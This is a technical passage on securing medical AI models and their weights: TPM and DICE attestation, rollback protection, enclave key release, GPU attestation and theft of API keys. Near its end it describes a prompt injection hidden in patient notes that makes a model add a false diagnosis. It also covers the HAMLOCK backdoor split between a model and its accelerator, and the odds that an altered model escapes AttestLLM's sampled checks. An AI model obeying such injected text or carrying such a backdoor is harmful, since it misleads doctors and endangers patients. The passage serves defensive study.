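A TPM normally signs its reports with a separate attestation key. To certify that key, a certificate authority encrypts a random number for the endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it only if it also holds the attestation key in question, so a correct reply proves that both keys are in the same TPM. The machine can then produce a quote, which is a signature over the verifier's nonce $n$ and a hash of the chosen registers:

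$$Q = \text{Sign}_{AK}\big(n,\ H(\text{PCR}_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \text{PCR}_k)\big)$$

Sealing uses the same registers locally, without a verifier. The device maker gives the TPM the key that decrypts the model and the register values expected after a normal start. The TPM encrypts the key and later releases it only if the registers match. If a thief starts the machine from a USB drive with ordinary Ubuntu, secure boot may accept Ubuntu, but the register values will differ, so the key will stay sealed. The inference program can also extend a register as soon as it has the key, so the TPM won't release it again until the machine restarts.

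Approved updates change the registers too. The maker must either reseal the key to the new values before the restart or use a policy under which the TPM accepts any values the maker has signed. A mistake in either would leave the computer unable to decrypt its model until someone repaired it.

### A separate chip or part of the processor

Device makers can use a discrete TPM, which is a separate chip, or a firmware TPM, which is a program running in a protected part of the main processor. On Jetson, the firmware TPM runs under OP-TEE, a small operating system that the processor isolates from Linux.

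A discrete TPM arrives with its endorsement certificate already installed by the TPM manufacturer. With a firmware TPM (fTPM), the device maker or a specialist contractor has to do that work. NVIDIA's process requires a secure server, a certificate authority that the hospital's or vendor's cloud services recognise, and a separate encrypted file for every device. The maker also has to enable the fTPM. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Does THOR support fTPM*, noah538 asked about support and received a reply confirming that Thor has it and quoting a startup log with the line "fTPM is not enabled."

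Neither a discrete TPM nor a firmware TPM is clearly safer for a bedside device. A discrete TPM connects to the processor through wires on the circuit board. Someone who opens the case can tap those wires and read a sealed key as the TPM releases it, unless the software encrypts the connection. A firmware TPM has no such wires, but it shares the processor with everything else, so a flaw in OP-TEE or the early boot programs could expose its secrets. Such a flaw would not expose a discrete TPM's private keys.

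### A new key for each layer of software

Some medical devices are too small or too cheap for a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs only a device secret that the hardware can hide soon after startup. The secret $U$ may be in fuses or come from a PUF. If $L_1, L_2, \dots$ are the layers of software in the order they start, then

$$K_1 = \text{KDF}\big(U, H(L_1)\big), \qquad K_{i+1} = \text{KDF}\big(K_i, H(L_{i+1})\big)$$

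The hardware calculates $K_1$, hides $U$ until the next restart, and starts the first layer. That layer measures the second, calculates $K_2$ for it, and erases its own secret before handing over control.

Suppose a device has a bootloader, an operating system and an inference program, and someone alters the operating system. $K_1$ stays the same, but $K_2$ and $K_3$ change, so the device can no longer decrypt anything protected with the old $K_2$ or $K_3$. Each layer also derives a signing key and issues a certificate for the next layer's key, and the certificate includes the next layer's hash. A verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the running software and see where the change occurred.

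Malware in the inference program can use $K_3$ while it runs but cannot calculate $K_2$ from it.

NVIDIA's key derivation for Orin is similar to DICE's but uses serial numbers and constants instead of hashes of the software. The endorsement key therefore stays the same after an update, which is convenient. It would also stay the same after an attack on the firmware, so secure boot has to keep altered firmware from reaching the key.

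### Copying the firmware to a second machine

Suppose a thief copies everything in the flash memory and on the disk of a bedside Orin computer and writes it to another machine of the same model, from the same device maker. The copy includes the boot programs, the operating system, the inference program, the encrypted weights, the certificate and the encrypted file containing $r$. It does not include the fuses. The second machine then starts as follows:

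1. The BootROM accepts the copied boot programs, because the fuses of both machines hold the same hash of the device maker's keys.
2. Every later signature is valid too. The measurements match the original's because the software is identical.
3. The machine opens the encrypted file. In NVIDIA's sample production process, one encryption key serves a whole batch, so the second machine can decrypt it. But the file also contains the first machine's serial number. Software in the protected part of the processor compares this with the serial number in the fuses, and the two disagree. The clone fails here.
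4. If an attacker got past that comparison, the second machine would still have a different $K_0$. It would derive a different endorsement key, which would not match the copied certificate. The clone could not produce a quote that a verifier would accept, or open a key sealed by the original TPM.

The comparison of serial numbers is an ordinary software check, and an attacker could bypass it through a flaw in that software. The mismatch in the last step is much harder to get around because the attacker would need the original's secret. This protection depends on how the firmware TPM stores its data. NVIDIA's TPM calculates $E$ at its first start and saves it in non-volatile memory. If that memory were an unencrypted area of the flash chip, the thief would have copied $E$ as well.

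A blank development board would fail sooner. With no fuses burned, it would not check signatures, but it could not decrypt the file either. If the device maker had also encrypted the boot programs, the copy would not start at all.

However, if the weights are unencrypted and no server requests an attestation quote, someone determined to copy the model can remove the checks and run it on any compatible board.

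### Old versions and flaws in approved software

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the software. In early 2025, for example, NVIDIA fixed a serious flaw in the UEFI firmware of Orin machines. According to heise online's *AI platforms*, an attacker with physical access could, in the worst case, use the chip's recovery mode to run malicious code. A reply in the forum thread *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX* advised upgrading to release 36.4.3. A thief with an upgraded machine might try to reinstall the older release, which the device maker also signed.

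NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how Orin blocks outdated boot software. Each boot program has a version number, and a signed configuration file lists the minimum version of each program that the machine will accept. In NVIDIA's example, the file requires version 3 of UEFI, so the machine does not start if someone installs version 1.

The thief could also put back the old configuration file, since its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the machine records the lowest acceptable version of the file itself in fuses. Each time that minimum goes up, the machine permanently burns one more bit. Orin has 128 such bits, enough for about one increase a month over ten years.

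The machine updates this counter only if the device maker has burned another fuse to allow it. Otherwise, the counter keeps its factory value, and a complete set of old files will start normally. Some machines keep two copies of the boot software so that they can recover from a failed update. On these machines, the counter matches the version of the older copy, so the old version remains usable until the maker has updated both.

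NVIDIA's list of version numbers covers the boot programs but not the Linux kernel, the inference program or the model. A hospital technician could restore a withdrawn version of a diagnostic model without triggering this protection. A verifier could still catch the change if the machine measured the model's weights and the verifier had removed the old version's hash from its list of approved values.

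Attackers can also exploit approved software. *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records a flaw in initrd, the temporary system that Linux uses to prepare the disk during startup. Someone with physical access could insert instructions into the command line without a password. The affected machines include the Thor generation. ONEKEY's *Security Advisory* describes what appears to be the same flaw and states that it bypasses secure boot. Every signature remains valid because the attacker changes what the approved software does without changing the software itself. Measured boot would expose the attack only if the machine also measured the command line.

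Neither method detects an attack that begins after startup. If a malformed scan exploits a bug in the inference program, the attacker's code runs inside a process that the machine has already measured. The registers do not change, so a new quote still matches the approved values, and the program already has the key to the weights.

### Checking the model itself

Some clinical prototypes barely check the model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a research system that suggests diagnoses in clinics without reliable internet. Its download script checks that the 1.93-gigabyte model file has the right length and begins with the right format marker. This catches an interrupted download, but an altered model of the same length would pass. Hashing the file would take seconds and detect any change.

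A machine with a TPM could hash the weights as it loads them and extend a register with the result. That covers only loading, and someone who controls the operating system could replace the weights in memory afterward. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats the check while a language model runs. The system is meant to protect hardware makers from resellers who replace the model that came with a device.

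The system puts a watermark, a series of secret bits, into every layer of the model. Before shipping, the maker runs 64 example sentences through the model and records the values that enter each layer. It then adjusts the weights of layer $i$ to minimise

$$\big|\,P_i\, M_i'(a_{i-1}) - b_i\,\big| + \alpha\, \lVert M_i' - M_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the original layer, $M_i'$ the adjusted one, $a_{i-1}$ the recorded input and $b_i$ the secret bits. A secret matrix $P_i$ converts the layer's output into bits. The first term makes those bits match $b_i$, and the second keeps the weights close to their original values. Layers with less extreme outputs get more bits, because changes to them harm the model less. Since the maker has recorded each layer's input, a checker can test one layer without running the rest.

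The device runs the checks in a trusted execution environment (TEE). After every 100 tokens, or word fragments, that the model writes, the TEE picks a few layers at random and copies them into its protected memory. It runs them on 16 of the recorded examples and compares the results with the recorded ones bit by bit. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The TEE recovered every watermark bit from all of them. In models without the watermark, between 56% and 81% of the bits happened to match, and no layer passed. The watermark reduced average accuracy by at most 0.15%. On a board with an eight-core Arm processor, the checks added 8.3% to 9.3% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy used. Running the whole model inside the TEE added 473% to 626% to the time per token.

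The random choice of layers means that an attacker can get lucky. If the model has $M$ layers, the attacker changes $t$ of them, and the TEE tests $k$ layers in each of $r$ rounds, the chance of escaping is

$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{M-t}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}\right)^{r}$$

If an attacker changes four layers of a 36-layer model and each round of checks tests four layers, the attacker has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection for ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens. A 300-token summary of a patient's notes would get only three rounds, which raises the chance to 23%. If the attacker changes only one layer, the chance of escaping all ten rounds is 31%. The checks would probably catch the change eventually, but the model might have produced several altered reports by then.

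The design has two weaknesses for clinical use. First, it assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, although the design is meant for devices that have passed through a dishonest reseller. Second, a cheat could show the TEE the genuine model while running another. Zhang and colleagues argue that a hypervisor, a program beneath the operating system that monitors the model's memory, would prevent this, but they do not report an experiment on it.

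The watermark also gives each device's copy of the model different weights, so a regulator could not check the copies against a single approved hash. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their method with simply hashing the sampled layers, which the TEE has already copied. A hash would catch every change to those layers, including changes the watermark misses because they don't affect the secret bits.

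Checking a hash of the weights doesn't confirm that the chip multiplies them correctly. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the accelerator that runs it. The attack alters at most a few neurons so that a secret mark in an image, such as a small red square, produces unusually large values. An extra circuit in the accelerator detects these values and changes the answer. On ordinary hardware, the model still classified the marked images correctly and passed leading software tests for backdoors. With the extra circuit, the attack always worked on three standard image sets, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. The circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

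If the regulator approved the altered model, its hash will match. The attack requires a dishonest chip designer or factory. Amgain and colleagues studied custom accelerators and left out general-purpose graphics processors like those in Jetson machines. They note that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely observed outside the laboratory.

### A terminal with no way to reply

Remote attestation needs a connection in both directions, because the verifier sends a nonce and the machine sends back a quote. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose a terminal for clinics that has no network connection and receives its data by satellite. The receiver contains no transmitter, so malware on the terminal cannot send anything back along that route. A patient's session works like this:

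1. A central server creates a new key pair, encrypts the patient's data with the public key, and broadcasts the result to that terminal.
2. The patient's phone displays the private key as an optical code that soon expires. The terminal reads it with its camera.
3. The terminal decrypts the data, erases the private key and runs the AI model locally.
4. It displays the result as another optical code, which the phone reads.

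The terminal's hardware identity consists of a device number, which the broadcast uses as an address, and a root key that the manufacturer burns into a secure part of the chip. Srinivasan and Vasu do not include attestation in the design. They assume that the hardware and firmware were genuine on delivery, and mention TPM attestation and measured boot only as possible ways to reduce the risk that this assumption is wrong. They say their whole argument depends on this assumption more than any other.

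A prototype has been built with a satellite receiver, a language model of about 2 billion parameters, the optical key exchange and the burned-in key. The paper gives a target of under three seconds per session but no measured times, and no results with patients. Its main evidence is a set of proofs that a remote attacker cannot reach the terminal. These proofs follow almost directly from the definitions. A machine without a network interface is not part of the network, so a worm spreading through the hospital's network cannot reach it.

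The proofs do not cover every version that Srinivasan and Vasu describe. One version uses an ordinary network card and blocks outgoing traffic with software. That machine is on the network, so the proof about worms does not apply. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a similar arrangement already in use at a hospital, a language model service for more than 10,000 workers in which rules on the host computer block outgoing connections. Such rules are useful, but an attacker who gained control of the host could remove them.

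In the satellite version, the operator cannot ask a stolen terminal for a quote or confirm that it has received an order to stop working. The order has to wait for the next broadcast, and a thief can block it by disconnecting the antenna. The terminal checks the signature on each software update, but someone with a transmitter could still replay an old signed update, so the terminal also needs a version counter like Orin's.

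The terminal could attest through the optical codes. The phone could pass it a nonce from a verifier, and the terminal could display its quote as one large QR code, which can hold the few hundred bytes needed. An infected phone could block the exchange but could not forge the TPM's signature.

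## Model weights released only to an attested server

Models too large for a bedside computer run on servers, and the vendor often doesn't control the server or the people who manage it. With attested key release, the vendor sends only encrypted weights and releases the decryption key after the server has proved which program will use it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, so the server's operating system cannot read the decrypted weights.

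AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a healthcare demonstration of this method. It uses MedGemma 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that answers medical questions about text and images. AWS says the project is unsuitable for production or clinical use and has not validated the accuracy of the model's answers.

### From the vendor's file to the enclave's memory

The demonstration uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts a large file and a second key encrypts the first. Let $W$ be the weights, $k$ a random data key, and $K$ a master key that stays inside AWS's key management service. The vendor stores

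$$C = \text{Enc}_k(W), \qquad c = \text{Enc}_K(k)$$

and deletes $k$. Anyone may copy $C$ and $c$, because both are useless without $K$.

The temporary key pair used in releasing the weights comes from the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

1. The vendor packs the inference program and its supporting software into an enclave image. The build tool calculates the image's measurements, and the vendor writes them into the policy that controls $K$.
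2. The hospital's server starts the enclave. The enclave's only connection is a channel to that server, which fetches $C$ and $c$ for it.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation. The hypervisor, the AWS software that keeps the virtual machines on a server apart, signs a document containing the enclave's measurements and its temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they differ, it refuses.
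5. If they match, the service recovers $k$ from $c$, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave decrypts $k$, uses it to decrypt $W$, and loads the model into its own memory.

The server carries every message, so it could copy the reply in step 5, but it couldn't decrypt the copy without the temporary private key, which never leaves the enclave. The server also can't substitute its own public key, because the hypervisor's signature covers the enclave's key.

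The setup takes about ten minutes. AWS then shows the model answering questions about a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a set of test results that suggest a heart attack.

### Gaps in the demonstration

A single AWS account acts as both vendor and hospital, so the same administrator controls the server and the master key. The setup script also downloads the weights to the server before encrypting them. This is harmless with a public model, but a real vendor would have to encrypt the weights on its own machines. AWS recommends separate accounts for the two parties and a licensing system that can withdraw a customer's access.

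The enclave runs in debug mode so that developers can read its startup messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor an enclave in this mode. They add that if a system allows weights to be decrypted in debug mode, someone could probably decrypt them outside an enclave too.

Patient data get less protection than the weights. The server fetches each scan from storage and passes it to the enclave. The system records every question and answer in a database outside the enclave, and AWS treats extra encryption of that database as optional. The vendor sees none of these data, because the hospital owns the server and the database, but malware on the server could read the scans.

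A hospital could close this gap by having the radiologist's workstation check the enclave's attestation and encrypt each scan with the public key in that attestation. Only that enclave could then read the scan, even if an attacker had relayed the attestation from another machine.

### Whom each party still has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider all regard one another as possible thieves. For a medical model on a rented server, this gives:

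| Party | What it wants | Whom it no longer has to trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Secret weights | The hospital and the server's administrators | The chip, the enclave program and the key service |
| Hospital | Private scans and answers | The vendor and the server's administrators | The chip and the enclave program |
| Cloud provider | Proof that it can see neither | The vendor and the hospital | The chip and the enclave program |

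All three depend on the enclave program, which handles the weights and the scans in readable form. If the vendor builds the program alone, the hospital cannot rule out a hidden function that copies scans, and if the provider builds it, the vendor cannot rule out one that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file with the same hash. Each party can then inspect the code and confirm that it produces the approved measurement.

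The vendor must also decide where to keep the master key. In the AWS demonstration, AWS supplies the server, signs the attestation and runs the key service, so the design protects the weights against the hospital much better than against AWS. AWS says its operators have no access to these systems, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, has reviewed that claim, but a vendor would find it hard to check independently.

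A stolen administrator password may be a more immediate danger than an attack on the enclave. Someone who takes over the vendor's cloud account could decrypt the weights directly after a short edit to the key policy. The vendor could avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but it would then have to write the attestation checks itself and protect the service from attacks over the internet. It could also run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it, but this is difficult with enclaves that have no permanent storage, since the key disappears when they stop.

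### Algorithms sent to hospital data

BeeKeeperAI, a company that grew out of a 2020 project at the University of California, San Francisco, has used enclaves with real patient records. The hospital encrypts its data, the developer encrypts its algorithm, and both are decrypted only inside the enclave. According to TechTarget's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*, the enclave runs in the hospital's own computing environment, so the hospital keeps control of the data.

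Microsoft Azure, whose cloud hosts BeeKeeperAI's platform, reports that in June 2021 BeeKeeperAI sent algorithms to two organisations that held patient data. The algorithms ran on identifiable records inside Intel SGX enclaves, an older type of TEE that isolates a single program. The platform gives the developer a report on the algorithm's performance and a summary of the data, then deletes both the algorithm and the data.

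Intel's *Privacy Preserving Data Collaboration Methods that Accelerate Healthcare Innovation*, from July 2021, names three clinical models that BeeKeeperAI had worked to validate. One estimated how stable a patient's circulation was, another detected COVID-19, and the third sorted people with diabetic eye disease by the treatment they needed. The data included health records, lung X-rays and photographs of the retina. Neither Intel nor Microsoft names the two sites or says which models ran there. This work was not patient care, since the enclave produced a report about an algorithm instead of a result for a patient's doctor.

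In October 2022 BeeKeeperAI announced a project in which scientists from the drug company Novartis trained and validated an algorithm to detect a rare childhood disease, using UCSF data on 28 children with the disease and 2,000 matched controls. BeeKeeperAI called this the first use of confidential computing to run an algorithm on protected health information without exposing the algorithm or the data. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's June 2021 account.

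The Novartis scientists received performance figures, adjusted the algorithm and ran it again on the same data. Repeated tuning on so few patients can make an algorithm look better than it is, so the planned tests at other hospitals matter.

The reports can also leak information. With 28 patients, one changed prediction moves the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points. A dishonest developer could submit an algorithm that behaves differently if one child's record contains a certain detail, then learn from the report whether it does. The hospital couldn't spot this by reading the algorithm, because the platform keeps the algorithm secret. BeeKeeperAI's co-founder told TechTarget that the platform checks for attempts to extract data.

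Later projects have moved only a little closer to patient care. In May 2025 BeeKeeperAI announced that the medical schools of Morehouse and Mount Sinai, the latter an investor in the company, would use its platform to test heart failure models. In May 2026 Massive Bio, which recruits patients for cancer trials, announced that it was using the platform to pre-screen patients in the Atlanta region. Pre-screening can affect which trials a patient is offered, but it is not diagnosis or treatment. None of these announcements describes an enclave that gives doctors diagnostic results about their own patients.

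### Why the GPU has to attest too

The AWS demonstration runs a small model on ordinary processors. Larger models need graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory, so an attestation from the main processor (CPU) does not cover them. A dishonest operator could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights as soon as the enclave sent them to it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to move model weights from a CPU enclave to a GPU. The first uses a GPU with its own TEE. The enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over, and the GPU decrypts them in protected memory. The second works with GPUs that have no TEE. The hardware allows only the enclave to use the GPU, but the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted, which leaves them open to some attacks.

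Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a system of the first kind from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. Its TEE on the Intel side is a confidential virtual machine, which protects a whole operating system instead of one program. The keys are released in five stages:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its firmware, and the chain of measurements continues up to the operating system.
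2. Code in the measured operating system sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report on its own state, signed with a key that it created at startup. A permanent identity key inside the GPU signs that startup key, and an NVIDIA certificate covers the identity key.
3. A verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
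4. An attestation service examines the CPU and GPU reports together. If it accepts both, it gives the virtual machine a signing key.
5. The virtual machine signs a hash of the inference program. If that hash is also on the approved list, the service releases the decryption keys.

The CPU and GPU attestation reports are linked because the CPU measured the code that requests the GPU's report. The two chips also establish a shared secret key that encrypts the traffic between them.

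Stage 5 addresses a problem specific to virtual machines. Many organisations manage their servers with Kubernetes, software that lets administrators open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues therefore release the keys to the approved program rather than to the whole machine, and disable the tools that could copy the program's memory.

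The check took about 1.2 seconds in total. But the team skipped one of the signature checks because the Intel processor was a pre-production model. The team also ignored GPU measurements that its verifier did not recognise. The time is a reasonable estimate, but the experiment does not show that the full check works.

### The cost in speed

Encryption between chips slows inference by an amount that depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested language models with protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. They published the results in June 2026 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

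| Model | GPUs | Batch size or simultaneous requests | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 8 | Standard vLLM | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard SGLang | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Patched SGLang | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 32 | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Patched SGLang | About 3% |

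SGLang and vLLM are programs that serve language models to many users. The MiniMax figures are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048.

On a single GPU, most of the delay comes from sending commands. Each command passes through an encrypted channel, which raises its cost from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer, so the added time was

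$$185 \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

This lengthened a step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a whole step and sending it as one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Standard SGLang normally copies each finished token back from the GPU while the next one is being calculated, but protection forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Nemotron avoids this slowdown because its design prevents this overlap even without protection. The patch moves the copying to a background task.

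When a model runs on several GPUs, they must also encrypt the data they send one another, and software cannot remove the resulting slowdown. It occurs mainly while the model reads the prompt, so throughput falls most when answers are short. On eight GPUs with 32 requests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, or roughly 190 words. A radiology department that used such a model to draft short conclusions might lose closer to 14% than 3%. Asad and Grunseid did not test medical models or images.

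Schambach and colleagues measured a larger overhead on the older H200. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 63% at a batch size of 1 to 35% at a batch size of 64. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that better software would remove some of this overhead, but the two teams used different serving programs and different GPUs.

Protection also makes a model slower to load. Asad and Grunseid give speeds of 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second for copying data to a protected GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 100 gigabytes of weights would therefore take 10 to 29 seconds instead of about two.

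### Any approved server, or one particular chip

The policy in the AWS demonstration checks the enclave's software and a signature from genuine AWS hardware. It does not check which physical server is asking. Any AWS server that the account allows to use the key, and that runs the same image, would get it. Most release policies are of this kind. If $m$ is the reported measurement and $M$ the set of approved ones, the rule is

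$$\text{release } k \iff \text{the signature is genuine and } m \in M$$

This keeps the weights secret as long as every chip in the class is secure. It doesn't limit where the model runs, so a hospital could pay for one server and start the approved enclave on ten. An attestation key extracted from any genuine chip in the class could also unlock the weights.

To bind the model to particular hardware, the vendor could record the identity keys of the hospital's processor and GPU when the server is installed. The policy would then add two conditions:

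$$d_{\text{CPU}} \in D_{\text{CPU}} \quad \text{and} \quad d_{\text{GPU}} \in D_{\text{GPU}}$$

Here each $d$ is the identity of a chip that signed a report, and each $D$ is a list of enrolled chips. The H200 already has a suitable permanent key, and Intel's reports trace to a certification key for the individual processor. Schambach and colleagues' policy includes the identity of the virtual machine, which is more specific than a class but doesn't identify a chip, because a virtual machine can run on any suitable hardware.

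Binding the weights to particular chips makes failures harder to recover from. If the only enrolled server works 99% of the time, the model is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Enrolling an equally reliable spare would cut this to about 53 minutes if the two fail independently, but the hospital has to buy and maintain the spare. In the cloud, the provider normally chooses the physical machine, so a restart could move the model to a chip that isn't enrolled. To prevent this, the hospital would have to reserve particular machines.

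Repairs are another problem, because each replacement GPU has a new identity that the vendor must add to the policy before the model can use it. If a server has eight enrolled GPUs and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will need replacing. To replace one at night, someone on call needs permission to edit the policy, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with that permission can also decrypt the weights. A vendor could reduce the risk by enrolling spares in advance and requiring two people to approve any later change.

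### A valid attestation and a wrong diagnosis

The key service doesn't check a model's quality before releasing the key, and it may not identify the model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose enclave program that can load many models, and in the AWS demonstration the weights are in a separate file that the enclave's measurements don't cover. A hospital would need a separate hash of the weights to confirm that the cleared version is running.

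Attestation also does not check the quality of the data. An enclave will calculate an accuracy score from wrongly labelled scans without indicating a problem. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which certified BeeKeeperAI's testing service, makes the hospital responsible for confirming that its data meet the developer's requirements.

A malformed scan could exploit a flaw in the approved program and expose the weights, as on a bedside computer. Fixing the flaw produces a new image with new measurements, but the vendor must also remove the old measurements from the policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key with a valid attestation and exploit the flaw. Removing the old measurements doesn't affect an enclave that already holds the key, so the hospital must also shut down every running copy of the old version.

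Some attacks work even when the enclave program has no flaw. In *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, Amanna and Shinde (2025) propose a design for hospitals on Google Cloud, where they work, and argue that attestation turns compliance into a verifiable technical fact. But they describe an attacker who hides an instruction in a patient's notes, telling the model to add that the patient shows strong signs of a certain condition. When a doctor later asks for a summary, the model may obey. The attestation would still be valid, because an approved program on a genuine chip would have produced the summary. Amanna and Shinde know of no large healthcare breach caused by such an attack.

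Once a result leaves the enclave, ordinary hospital software stores and displays it, and can still file a correct result under the wrong patient.

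## A stolen API key and a key that cannot leave the device

A hospital that doesn't run a model itself can send scans or notes to a vendor's AI service. The service usually identifies the customer by an API key that the hospital's software sends with every request. An ordinary API key is a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds a copy. A proof-of-possession token also needs a fresh signature from a particular private key. If that private key stays inside a chip, a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

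### Stolen AI keys and built-in passwords

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer API keys to generate illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service. They had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and named four in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that resold access along with instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on.

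The trade in stolen access has since grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers thefts investigated by Mandiant, its security business. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. In another, a reseller charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and left the victim with almost $1 million in costs.

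In several incidents, the victim had never switched on the AI services the attackers used. A hospital that only stores images in a cloud account could therefore face the same bill. Google's list of affected industries covers finance, retail, technology and transport, but not healthcare.

Medical devices have long had credentials that anyone can copy. In June 2013, ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, issued the alert *Medical Devices Hard-Coded Passwords* after two researchers found passwords built into roughly 300 devices from about 40 vendors. Someone who knew such a password might be able to change critical settings or replace the firmware.

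Researchers reported the same problem in March 2022 in Axeda, a program that manufacturers use to service equipment remotely. Healthcare Dive reports that its flaws may have affected more than 150 products from over 100 companies, and that more than half of the devices were in healthcare. The flaws included hard-coded credentials, which the US cybersecurity agency rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to MedTech Dive, GE Healthcare, Varian and Elekta were among the manufacturers with affected products. In both cases researchers reported a weakness, not an attack on patients.

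None of these passwords gave access to an AI service, but a vendor that built the same AI key into every scanner would repeat the mistake. A thief who extracted the key from one second-hand machine could use the service as any of the scanners, and the vendor couldn't revoke the key without cutting off every customer.

### Why a copy works anywhere

When a service receives a request with a bearer token, it checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and permits the request. It doesn't check which machine sent the request, so a copy of the token also works from a laptop in another country.

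Passwords and multi-factor authentication don't stop an attacker from using a stolen access token, because the user completes both before the service issues it. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a web page that one group of attackers disguised as an application portal. The attackers used the page to send visitors to the real AI service and ask them to paste back a block of data that contained an active access token. With that token, the attackers needed neither the password nor the second factor.

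Malware collects tokens in bulk. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examines a free sample of stolen data that criminals released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The sample held files from 5,871 infected machines, including passwords, session tokens and API keys. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers used an exposed credential in a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone noticed.

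A spending cap limits the bill, but if a thief uses up the day's allowance, the service will also refuse the hospital's own scans. Revoking the key cuts off both the thief and the hospital, and if 40 workstations share it, someone has to install a new key on each one. The thief may also be able to read patient data if the service stores uploaded files or past answers under the same account.

### From a key in the chip to a signed request

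A device can avoid these problems by proving, each time it uses the service, that it holds a private key which never leaves its hardware. Setting this up takes four steps:

1. The device's TPM, or another protected component, creates a key pair. It keeps the private key $sk$ and gives out the public key $pk$.
2. The device asks a certificate authority for a certificate for $pk$ and attests its hardware and software. The authority checks the attestation and issues the certificate.
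3. The device presents the certificate to a token service and proves that it holds $sk$. The token service returns a token that lasts a few minutes and contains a hash of the key or the certificate.
4. The device uses the token with a new signature from $sk$, made either once for each connection or once for each request.

Two published standards cover the last two steps. Both extend OAuth 2.0, the framework many web services use to issue tokens. Both are Proposed Standards, the first of two levels on the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track.

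RFC 8705, from February 2020, ties a token to a device's certificate using mutual TLS, a form of ordinary web encryption in which both the client and the server present certificates. During connection setup, the device signs a hash of the messages exchanged so far. These include fresh random numbers, so an old signature can't be reused. The service then checks that the certificate hash in the token matches the device's certificate. One signature covers every request on that connection. When the device renews its certificate, its existing tokens stop working and it has to request new ones.

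RFC 9449, from September 2023, ties a token to individual requests. Its name is Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. The token service issues

$$T = \text{Sign}_{\text{service}}\big(\text{device},\ \text{permissions},\ \text{expiry},\ H(pk)\big)$$

and the device sends $T$ together with a proof that it makes for that request:

$$P = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{ID},\ H(T)\big)$$

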